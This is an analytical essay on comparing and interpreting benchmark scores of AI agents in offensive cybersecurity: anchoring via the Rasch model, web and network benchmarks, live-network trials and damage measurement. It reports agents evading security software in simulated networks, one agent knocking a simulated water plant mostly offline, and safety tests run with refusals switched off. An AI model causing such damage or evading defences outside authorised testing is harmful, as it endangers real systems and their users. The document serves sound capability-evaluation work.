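The D-CIPHER harness running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 19.0% of NYU CTF Bench, 22.5% of Cybench and 44% of a set of tasks from Hack The Box. Since the model and harness were the same, the choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. In their survey, He and colleagues also say that an agent called PentestAgent scored 74.2% on its makers' own 67 targets but 21% on AutoPenBench. That comparison is less reliable, because elsewhere in the survey they attribute the 21% to AutoPenBench's own agent.

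To measure progress, an evaluator has to give old and new models the same tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same two simulated networks, one with a 32-step attack and the other with a 7-step attack. Unlike an average over a changing set of benchmarks, these results can show a trend in ability.

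Difficulty also varies within a test. Across Cybench's 40 tasks, the slowest first solution by human competitors took 747 times as long as the fastest. An agent that scores 40% on such a test may have solved only the easy tasks.

### Different skills

Even when two agents attempt the same tasks, their ranking may reverse if the mix of tasks changes. In *AWE*, Jaswal and Baghel (2026) built a harness with a separate agent for each class of flaw and ran it on the XBOW suite with Claude Sonnet 4. They compared its results with those published for MAPTA, which used GPT-5.

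| Flaw class | Tasks | Solved by AWE | Solved by MAPTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 23 | 20 | 13 |
| Template injection | 13 | 7 | 11 |
| Command injection | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| SQL injection | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Blind SQL injection | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Whole suite | 104 | 54 | 80 |

In blind SQL injection, the server's reply doesn't show the data, so the attacker has to infer it from signs such as delays. Command injection makes the server run operating system commands.

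MAPTA solved far more of the suite, but AWE did better at cross-site scripting. If both systems kept their success rates for each class of vulnerability, AWE would score about 80% and MAPTA 62% on a test with 80% cross-site scripting tasks, 10% template injection and 10% command injection. With equal shares of the three classes, AWE would score 62% and MAPTA 74%.

The XBOW results support a comparison of the two complete systems, but they don't show whether the model or the harness caused the overall gap. The result for cross-site scripting is better evidence about the harness, because AWE scored higher there with what Jaswal and Baghel consider the weaker model. AWE solved only nine tasks that MAPTA missed, and at least seven of them involved cross-site scripting.

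Jaswal and Baghel chose Claude Sonnet 4 after testing three models on DVWA. All three ran in the AWE harness, so their scores support a comparison of the models, though a weak one. On blind SQL injection, Claude succeeded 70% of the time, GPT-4o 60% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55%. The paper reports ten trials per model and flaw type, but ten trials cannot produce a 55% success rate. The difference between seven and six successes in ten could also easily be chance.

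Claude's 70% on DVWA comes from repeated attempts at one exercise, while AWE's 67% on blind SQL injection in the XBOW suite is two out of three separate tasks, so the similarity between the scores means little.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested another skill, gaining control of a server's command line when given only its address. They put each of 30 published flaws in open-source software on ten servers, for a total of 300. Each server also ran one or three services with no known flaw. All 19 models used the same harness, with two scanning tools and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attack programs.

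An agent in this test mainly has to identify the vulnerable service, choose the right program and configure it. Gemini 3 Pro exploited one flaw that became public after the model's training data ended, because Metasploit already had a program for it. Its attack on another flaw, for which Metasploit had no program, failed. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of failures to the limits of the tools and 42% to the models' misuse of them. The best score, 69.3%, is therefore hard to compare with scores on the XBOW suite, where agents attack applications written for the test and can write their own scripts.

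The models in the study can be compared with each other, but the 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws. If the 300 results were independent, the 95% interval for Gemini's overall rate of 69% would be 64% to 74%. If the ten servers with the same flaw almost always gave the same result, the interval would be about 51% to 83%.

### Different conditions

Luo and colleagues used pass@3, which counts a server as compromised if any of three attempts works. An agent that succeeds in 40% of independent attempts would score 78% under this rule, but only 40% on the same tasks if it were scored on single attempts.

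Guidance can have a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues gave more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate on the web tasks rose from 16.1% to 33.0%.

The number of targets presented at once also matters. In CTFExplorer, Rani and colleagues ran 40 web challenges on one machine, so the agents had to choose which to attempt.

| Model | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Services worked through |
|---|---|---|---|
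| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 | 29 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 40 |

These models ran in one harness with the same initial limits for each service, so their results can be compared, though their ranking depends on whether wrong flags count against a model. The differences are also small for a test of 40 tasks. The Wilson intervals for Gemini's 11 flags (16% to 43%) and GPT-5.2's seven (9% to 32%) overlap.

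Rani and colleagues also divided the number of solved targets by the number explored. For Claude Opus 4.5 this gives 7/31, or 22.6%. They report 64.5% for Gemini, but 11 flags from 40 services would be 27.5%. Either the calculation used a different denominator or the figure is wrong, so the 64.5% shouldn't be used in a ranking.

It is unknown how much the other targets lowered these scores, but Luo and colleagues tested the effect of adding distracting services. The 19 models averaged 38.9% with one distracting service and 36.2% with three. They report this gap of 2.7 percentage points as a relative difference of 7.3%. Three distracting services are far fewer than the 39 in CTFExplorer, so this small effect may not hold there.

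### Linking two tests through an anchor

An anchor is a model or task shared by two tests. GPT-5.5 was the anchor in the opening example, and it settled the order because one agent scored above it and the other below. If both agents score above the anchor, the evaluator has to work out which is further ahead. The Rasch model, which test designers use to put different exams on one scale, offers a way to do this:

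P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b))

Here P is the chance that an agent solves a task, θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The formula can be rearranged to give

θ − b = ln(P/(1 − P))

The right-hand side is called the logit of P. It is 0 for a success rate of 50%, positive for higher rates and negative for lower ones.

Suppose model A takes test 1, model B takes test 2, and the anchor takes both.

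| Model and test | Success rate | Logit | Distance above the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on test 1 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Anchor on test 1 | 60% | 0.41 | |
| B on test 2 | 40% | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| Anchor on test 2 | 20% | −1.39 | |

A and the anchor faced the same difficulty on test 1, so subtracting the anchor's logit from A's removes b and leaves the difference in ability. The same works for B and the anchor on test 2. A and B are both 0.98 above the anchor, which makes them equally able even though A's score is twice B's. The anchor's logit is 1.79 lower on test 2 than on test 1, so test 2 is estimated to be harder by that amount. The model also predicts that A would score 40% on test 2 and B 80% on test 1, which an evaluator could check.

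Subtracting the percentages would also give a tie here, at 20 points each, but only because of the numbers in the example. An agent that scores 95% when the anchor scores 75% is 1.85 above it on the logit scale, while one that scores 70% when the anchor scores 50% is only 0.85 above it, even though both lead by 20 points.

All four success rates have sampling error, and the comparison of A with B combines the errors. For n independent tasks, the standard error of a logit is about 1/√(nP(1 − P)). If each test has 100 tasks and each model attempts every task once, the 95% margin around the difference between A and B is 0.89. B's predicted score of 80% on test 1 has an interval from about 65% to 89%. With 15 tasks per test, the median in Happe and Cito's review, the margin around the difference between A and B would be 2.3, so their tie would be almost no evidence that they were equally able.

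### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that one ability determines success on both tests. Luo and colleagues' results give this some support. Across 14 of their models, the success rate correlated with the score on LiveBench, a test of general ability, at 0.89 with one distracting service and 0.83 with three. But the models ranged from weak ones released in 2024 to the best of late 2025. A range that wide can produce a high correlation even if models of similar strength differ in the flaws they can exploit.

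AWE and MAPTA clearly violate the assumption. On the logit scale, AWE is 1.6 above MAPTA at cross-site scripting and 1.7 below it at command injection. If MAPTA were the anchor, AWE would look much stronger or much weaker than MAPTA depending on which of these flaws the test contained.

This simple version of the method also assumes that all tasks within a test are equally difficult. Suppose instead that half the tasks in test 1 are so easy that every model solves them. Then the anchor, which scored 60% overall, solved 20% of the hard half, and A, which scored 80%, solved 60% of it. On those hard tasks A is 1.79 above the anchor, not 0.98, and is therefore better than B. Evaluators can avoid this error by estimating a separate difficulty for each task, but they need each model's result on every task, and many papers publish only totals.

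The harness and other conditions must also stay the same. GPT-5's score on the XBOW suite varied by about 12 percentage points depending on which ordinary coding agent was used as the harness. If a weaker harness lowered the anchor's score on test 1 from 60% to 48%, A would appear to be 1.47 above the anchor and better than B, although neither A nor B had changed.

Memorisation breaks the link if either the compared model or the anchor remembers solutions. Suppose A and the anchor could each solve 60% of test 1 by skill alone, but A also remembers published solutions to half of the remaining tasks. A scores 80% and appears to be 0.98 above the anchor. If the anchor remembers solutions instead, the error affects every comparison made through it. An anchor that scores 60% but could solve only 40% without recall makes test 1 look too easy. A's true lead over the anchor would be 1.79, but the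 link would still give 0.98 and a tie with B.

A second anchor can reveal such problems, because each anchor should give about the same difference in difficulty between the tests if the assumptions hold. Three of the models in Luo and colleagues' study were also tested on CTFExplorer, so we can try this with real results. The server percentages below combine the results for both numbers of distracting services.

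| Model | 300 servers | CTFExplorer | Estimated difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 27.5% | 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.0% | 17.5% | 2.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.3% | 17.5% | 1.44 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2 on the servers, but the two found the same number of flags in CTFExplorer. Although this disagreement could be chance with so few flags, it affects predictions made with the link. If another model scored 40% on CTFExplorer, its predicted score on the servers would be 74% with GPT-5.2 as the anchor and 86% with Claude. Even 74% may not be achievable with the tools that Luo and colleagues supplied. The two studies also used different harnesses, and only one counted the best of three attempts, so these estimates reflect test conditions as well as task difficulty.

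### What makes a comparison more reliable

Several anchors are better than one, especially if they range from weak to strong and all run in the same harness on both tests. At least one should be an open-weight model, which evaluators can keep, because a company may change or withdraw a model it offers only online. Shared tasks can also be anchors. Nine of CTFExplorer's challenges come from NYU CTF Bench, which presents each challenge alone. An evaluator could run one agent on those nine in both settings to measure the effect of choosing among targets.

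A conventional scanner is an easy baseline to add. Testers can keep using the same version for years, and it has no training data that could contain the solutions. But it mostly finds flaws that match known patterns, so if it finds 20% of the flaws in each of two applications, they may still differ greatly in flaws that take several steps to exploit. Scanner makers also test their products on practice applications, as ZAP's developers do with Juice Shop, so a scanner may do unusually well on them.

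Researchers have also long wanted human baselines. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) set out to compare agents with both human testers and traditional tools. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues tested ten professionals, six existing agents and their own agent, ARTEMIS, on the same university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS came second overall. These results support a ranking of the participants on that network. To link the results to another test, the researchers would need the same professionals, or a similar group, to take both tests.

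A human baseline depends on who attempts the tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier RAND study in which participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI tools. A baseline near zero shows that a task is hard for that group but not how hard. For Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, an experienced tester solved every challenge before the models tried it. This shows that the challenges can be solved, but results from one expert who solved them all can't show which are harder.

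Agents with the same time limit can use very different numbers of tokens. AWE and MAPTA both had ten minutes per task, but AWE used 1.12 million tokens on the whole suite and MAPTA used 54.9 million. On AISI's simulated networks, performance kept rising as agents used more computing power, so evaluators should compare two agents at several computing budgets, giving both the same budget each time.

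Both tests also need fixed versions of the target, the harness and the scoring rule. A change to the scoring rule can affect some benchmarks more than others. For example, Milner and colleagues found that their correction for unsupported flags depended more on the benchmark than on the model.

Evaluators should publish scores for each flaw class. Readers can then compare two agents on the classes that both tests cover, or calculate what each would score with the same mix of classes. This works only if each class has enough tasks. AWE and MAPTA both solved all three XBOW tasks on XML external entities, but the 95% Wilson interval for three out of three is 44% to 100%.

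### Comparisons that remain unsupported

An anchor is of little use if it solves none of the tasks or nearly all of them. He et al. report that every agent tested on PACEbench scored zero on tasks behind a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests. The logit of zero is minus infinity, so those results can't show how much harder these tasks were than the rest. GPT-5.5 in Codex solves nearly all of the XBOW suite, so it is a poor anchor for ranking stronger agents there.

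Some results measure different quantities. CTFAgent, a harness for capture-the-flag tasks, ranked above 88% of human teams in PicoCTF, while another system solved 86.7% of a set of 15 problems. The first figure depends on who entered the competition, and it can't be converted into a success rate unless the organisers also publish which tasks each participant solved. A vendor's count of reported findings has the same limitation.

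Most commercial products also can't be ranked against research agents. In a survey of 81 papers, He and colleagues found that none had tested either of two such products, Pentera and NodeZero, on a shared benchmark. If a vendor publishes only its own product's score on a private target, outsiders have no other score to compare it with, and they can't produce one without access to the target or the product.

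Even a good link applies only to agents similar to the anchors. If an evaluator linked two web tests using several general-purpose models in Codex as anchors, the link might predict how another such model would do. It would predict AWE's results poorly, because AWE's success depends much more than theirs on whether the test contains cross-site scripting.

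## Judging what a score says about attacks on real systems

A Juice Shop score is a poor guide to what an agent could do to a company's live shop, because Juice Shop leaves out much of what makes a real attack hard. It has more than a hundred flaws in one small program, while an ordinary shop may have only a handful. Nobody monitors the traffic or blocks suspicious requests. There are no other machines for the agent to move to and no other customers using the shop. If the server crashes, the evaluator restarts it.

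Researchers have built tests that restore these conditions, usually one or two at a time. Many of the results are for models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date as measures of current ability. They are still useful for comparing conditions within a test, such as how a model does on the same flaws with and without a description.

### Ordinary software with few flaws

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 published flaws, all rated "critical" for severity, in free web applications. An agent succeeded if it achieved any of eight effects, such as reading a secret table, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. The agent always had the application's address and the list of effects, and in one of the two conditions it also had the public catalogue's short description of the flaw.

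With GPT-4o and five attempts per flaw, agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without the description and up to 25% with it. The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best result with a description, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The harness designed for Cybench was the weakest of the three. Zhu and colleagues explain that it suits exercises with a clear target, but an agent has to explore a real application before it knows what to attack.

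A description of the flaw can also hurt an agent's performance. The general-purpose harness AutoGPT did better without one because it could look for easier flaws. In a payroll program, for example, it broke in through the login form and ignored the page with the catalogued flaw.

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested detection and exploitation separately. They rebuilt 25 real software systems with 40 flaws that had each earned a reward of $10 to $30,485. In the detection task, the agent got the source code and had to find a flaw and write a working attack. In the exploitation task, it also got the full report on the flaw.

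With up to three attempts, OpenAI's Codex running o3 did best at detection, succeeding on five of the 40 flaws (12.5%). A simple harness running Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at exploitation, succeeding on 67.5%, but it succeeded on only 5% when it had to find the flaw itself. The detection scores were probably too low even in 2025, because an agent usually got no credit for finding a flaw that wasn't on the list.

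Naming the general class of the flaw almost doubled the rewards that the eight agents would have earned for detection, from $9,700 to $18,705 in total. Many of Juice Shop's challenge descriptions reveal at least that much, so a score obtained with them mostly measures exploitation.

AgentCyberRange (Liu and colleagues, June 2026) used 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Some of the flaws were not yet public, and the researchers had planted others in realistic parts of the software. GPT-5.5's success rate was 16.1% when it had only each application's address and 33.0% when it also had hints, which could include the vulnerable addresses and the class of each flaw. Finding the flaw was therefore still a large obstacle in mid-2026, but the agent failed on two thirds of the flaws even with hints.

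Agents in the same test also found flaws that were not on the list. One, a previously unknown weakness in the popular image-generation program ComfyUI, let an attacker write files to the server. An agent that scores low on a fixed list can still find flaws that matter outside the test.

### Firewalls and harmless machines

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) put known flaws behind three widely used web application firewalls. Each firewall was the latest stable version and had no published weakness, so the agent had to find a new way past it. Seven models had up to five attempts at each of the three tasks, and none succeeded at any of them.

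The paper concludes that the models could not defeat standard defences, but its three defended tasks are weak evidence for this. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved only 41% of the tasks with a single undefended flaw, so it might have failed some of the defended tasks even without the firewall. Running the same tasks with and without the firewall would have shown whether the firewall caused the failures.

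The conclusion is also dated. Some networks in AgentCyberRange had honeypots or machines with security software, and agents altered their attacks to get past that software. They also set off honeypots and left signs that could alert defenders. On a company's network, either mistake could have ended the attack. Security software on a machine blocks different things from a firewall that filters web requests, so it remains unclear how current agents would do against the three firewalls.

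PACEbench also mixed vulnerable machines with fully updated ones. Several models could exploit one particular flaw when the vulnerable machine was the only one in the test, but none did when it was one of several. On a real network, an agent that assumes every machine has a flaw could use up its budget on machines that have none.

Besides harmless machines, a working network has people constantly logging in, changing data and setting off false alarms. This activity can hide an attacker, or lead the attacker to mistake an ordinary change for the effect of an attack. A private copy of Juice Shop has no such activity unless the evaluator adds simulated customers.

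### Attacks across several machines

A Juice Shop challenge ends when the attack has the intended effect, but taking control of a web server may be only the start of an attack on a company. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* argues that tests of single tasks help isolate a skill but are insufficient for judging real attacks, which require many different tasks in sequence.

Suppose an attack has 32 necessary steps and the agent has the same independent chance of succeeding at each. With a 95% chance per step, it completes the whole attack in 19% of runs (0.95³²). With a 99% chance, it does so in 72%. A test of single steps with a few dozen tasks could easily miss this difference in per-step success, even though it nearly quadruples the rate of complete attacks. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the actual numbers would differ.

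Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.41 on single flaws in PACEbench, but only 0.27 on chains of flaws across several machines. In one chain, agents took over the outermost server but got no further into the network.

AgentCyberRange has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks on these networks, and 46.3% when given more concrete hints. This is higher than its rate on the web tasks, but the two sets of tasks are too different to show that spreading through a network is easier than breaking in. Liu and colleagues report that agents often failed partway through a chain and that results varied between repeated runs.

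The UK's AI Security Institute built its 32-step attack on a simulated network called The Last Ones. Evaluators can count the steps an agent completes, but the steps are not equally hard, so completing half of them does not mean doing half the work. Outside researchers cannot check the results by rerunning the attack because the network is not public.

### A live network with human professionals

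Lin and colleagues compared ARTEMIS with ten professionals on a university's working computer science network. They counted what each participant found in up to ten hours. Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity, with 1 severity point for a minor observation and 8 for a critical flaw.

The version of ARTEMIS that combined several models reported 11 flaws, nine of them valid, and came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4. Lin and colleagues also gave Cybench results for some of the agents.

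| Participant | Cybench | Points on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |
| Median professional | Not tested | 59.0 |

With GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored almost the same on Cybench, but ARTEMIS earned nearly three times as many points on the live network. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS helps the model plan and keep working over a long period, but adds no hacking knowledge. That help matters little in a short exercise on one machine. On the live network, CyAgent stopped on its own after just under two hours. MAPTA, which had solved 77% of the XBOW suite, found nothing there because it refused the task.

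Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With these hints, it found each flaw at least once. As in BountyBench, recognising where to attack seems to have been harder than carrying out the attack.

Some of the differences had little to do with hacking skill. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page that ARTEMIS struggled to use. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server by reaching its outdated page from the command line, while none of the professionals got in, because their browsers would not load the page. An evaluator would not learn about either difference from a Juice Shop score, because an agent can do most things there by sending requests.

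Even this test left out resistance from defenders, because the university's staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked. It also had too few participants for a useful significance test, and the models date from 2025. Nobody can repeat it exactly, because the university fixed the flaws before the results came out.

### The cost of causing damage

Professional testers have to avoid disrupting the business that hired them. Attackers may have reason to be careful too, since a crashed shop quickly attracts attention. Most benchmark scores don't account for damage, and in CVE-Bench an agent could succeed by taking the site offline.

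*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project by Ho, scored damage separately from findings. Four models each spent 30 minutes on a simulated business website and 30 minutes on a simulated water-treatment plant. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the target still worked for an ordinary user, and availability was the share of checks that passed.

| Model | Target | Flaws found | Availability | Customer records exposed |
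|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Website | 8 of 11 | 100% | 21,619 |
| Claude Haiku | Website | 7 of 11 | 65% | 4,659 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Water plant | 2 of 10 | 100% | Not applicable |
| Claude Haiku | Water plant | 8 of 10 | 17% | Not applicable |

The count of exposed records includes repeated views of the same record, so it is not the number of people affected. The other two models, from Google and Qwen, caused none of this damage but found at most one flaw on each target.

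Each model had only one run per target, so these results are not enough to rank the models. They do show that an agent can find most of the flaws while making the system almost unusable. Juice Shop evaluators could measure usability in a similar way, with little extra work, by having a program browse the shop and add items to a basket at regular intervals during each run.

Ho did not measure whether a security team would have noticed the agents. To measure this, evaluators would need to record when the first alert appeared and how far the agent had got by then.

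### Real systems with no planted flaws

In June 2026, the security company Irregular published the first version of *FrontierCyber*, another kind of test. Its targets are current phones, databases, software services and networks with their normal defences. Nobody has planted a flaw, and the agent gets no hint about where to look. The agent starts from a fixed position with a fixed objective, such as reading the contacts on a phone from a web page that the phone has opened. A hidden flag or similar evidence confirms success.

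The designers of an ordinary benchmark know at least one solution to each task, so they have some idea of how hard it is. Irregular has to estimate the difficulty before the first run. The estimate takes into account how complex the system is, how closely other researchers have examined it, how strong its defences are and how many steps an attack would probably need. Irregular then puts each challenge into one of four bands, from Easy to Elite. After the runs, it compares the estimates with what the models achieved.

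Agents may make substantial progress without reaching the objective, so Irregular places tripwires in the systems to detect it. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to find out which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions. Reviewers then have to work out how.

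Real systems also change. A flaw that was unknown in June may have a published explanation by September, so a test of finding the flaw becomes a test of using public information. Irregular therefore ties each score to a dated snapshot that fixes the challenges, software versions and scoring rules. It advises against comparing a June run of one model with a September run of another, even on the same snapshot, because the challenges may have become easier. To measure progress, evaluators have to run the old and new models at the same time.

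Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* points out that nobody knows in advance how hard a real, unsolved target will be. This makes failure difficult to interpret, because a challenge that no model solves may be very hard or may have no solution. Irregular therefore interprets results across the whole suite, but that doesn't show whether any single challenge can be solved.

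Irregular says models solved some challenges and found previously unknown flaws, including a chain of flaws that gave access to private information on a phone. Its announcement gives no success rates, so outsiders cannot yet judge how accurate the difficulty estimates are. The discoveries, if other researchers confirm them, will be much stronger evidence of the ability to attack real systems than any score on a practice application.

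### What success and failure show

On an easy public target, failure can be more informative than success. An agent that cannot bypass Juice Shop's login or open another customer's basket is unlikely to break into a well-defended company. Success at both tasks shows basic skills, but many agents with those skills would still fail against the company.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could break into defended companies without help. Of models that can do this, 99% would pass an easy web test, but so would 90% of those that can't. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

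0.2 × 0.99 / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.22

The pass raised the team's estimate by only two percentage points. A failure would lower it to 2%, by the same calculation with failure rates of 1% and 10%, so a failure should reassure the team a great deal.

A failed test is good evidence of weakness only if the test gives the agent a fair chance. If one test in five fails for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a refusal or a missing tool, a failure lowers the estimate only from 20% to 16%. A safety team that took GPT-6 Astra's low rank on CyberBench as evidence of weakness could make a serious mistake.

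Before treating a model's failure as reassuring, the team should check that the agent had suitable tools and enough budget, that the model did not refuse, and that someone else could solve the task from the same starting point. Trying more than one harness also helps.

With FrontierCyber, by contrast, a success is more informative than a failure. An agent that reaches the objective on a current phone has shown that it can attack one. If the agent fails, the phone may have had no flaw that anyone could have found within the budget.

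Even when a model succeeds against a real system, the harm it could cause also depends on who can use it, what it costs, how quickly defenders respond and whether the attacker could have done the same with existing tools. ARTEMIS running GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour, well below the cost of a professional, which suggests that price would not have been much of an obstacle. However, the test did not measure what an unskilled person could achieve with it.

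### Whether easy targets are still worth using

A strong argument for Juice Shop and similar targets is that they take little work to set up and supervise. Anyone can start a fresh copy in minutes, while Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours of work to reproduce each flaw in CVE-Bench. Lin and colleagues needed a researcher to watch every agent and a member of the university's staff to watch the network. Tests on one's own copy are also legal and easy to repeat.

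Results on easy targets also help explain failures on hard ones. GPT-5.5 in Codex solves nearly all of the XBOW suite, so its low score on AgentCyberRange's web tasks is unlikely to come from a lack of basic technique or a broken harness.

The main argument against public hacking benchmarks is that they are saturated, meaning that so many models score near the maximum that the tests no longer separate them. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (July 2026), Constantin reported that David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless" by late 2025. Slater said his company's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so he has a commercial reason to say this. The low scores on AgentCyberRange also show that researchers can still build public tests that strong models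 mostly fail.

However, he is largely right about single-flaw web exercises. The XBOW suite can no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another, and even the local models in McGrath's test passed most of their Juice Shop runs. Familiarity with the published solutions makes high Juice Shop scores even harder to interpret.

Irregular sells its own evaluations but still sees uses for saturated benchmarks. Evaluators can use them to confirm that a model has reached a certain level, notice if a new version has become worse, compare smaller models and measure particular skills. These seem to be the right uses for Juice Shop. It is a good first check of a new harness and a reasonable test of a small model that runs on a laptop, but a poor way to rank the strongest models.

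### Scores in safety decisions

AI companies and government institutes have relied on capture-the-flag results. Zhang and colleagues note that the British and American institutes used Cybench in their joint test of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before its release in October 2024. Anthropic also used it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. At the time, most agents failed most of the tasks, so a low score was some evidence that a model was not yet dangerous.

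That reasoning no longer works for strong models. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, can solve most medium-difficulty Cybench tasks without cheating. Once a model passes a test, the safety team needs a harder one to find out whether the model can attack real systems, and simple web challenges can't serve as that test.

Government testing has moved in this direction. The UK institute tests models on attacks across simulated networks, and CAISI has an internal version of CVE-Bench. According to Constantin, US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing the most capable models. Keeping the tasks secret protects them from contamination and keeps working attacks away from criminals, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results.

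A simple web test can save a safety team work at the start. If a small model has good tools, does not refuse and still fails basic web challenges, the team may reasonably skip an expensive test on a simulated company network. If the model passes, the team should test it on real software without describing the flaw to it, then on defended targets and attacks across several machines. The team should base its decision about safeguards mainly on these later tests, run with a large budget and with the model's refusals and filters switched off.
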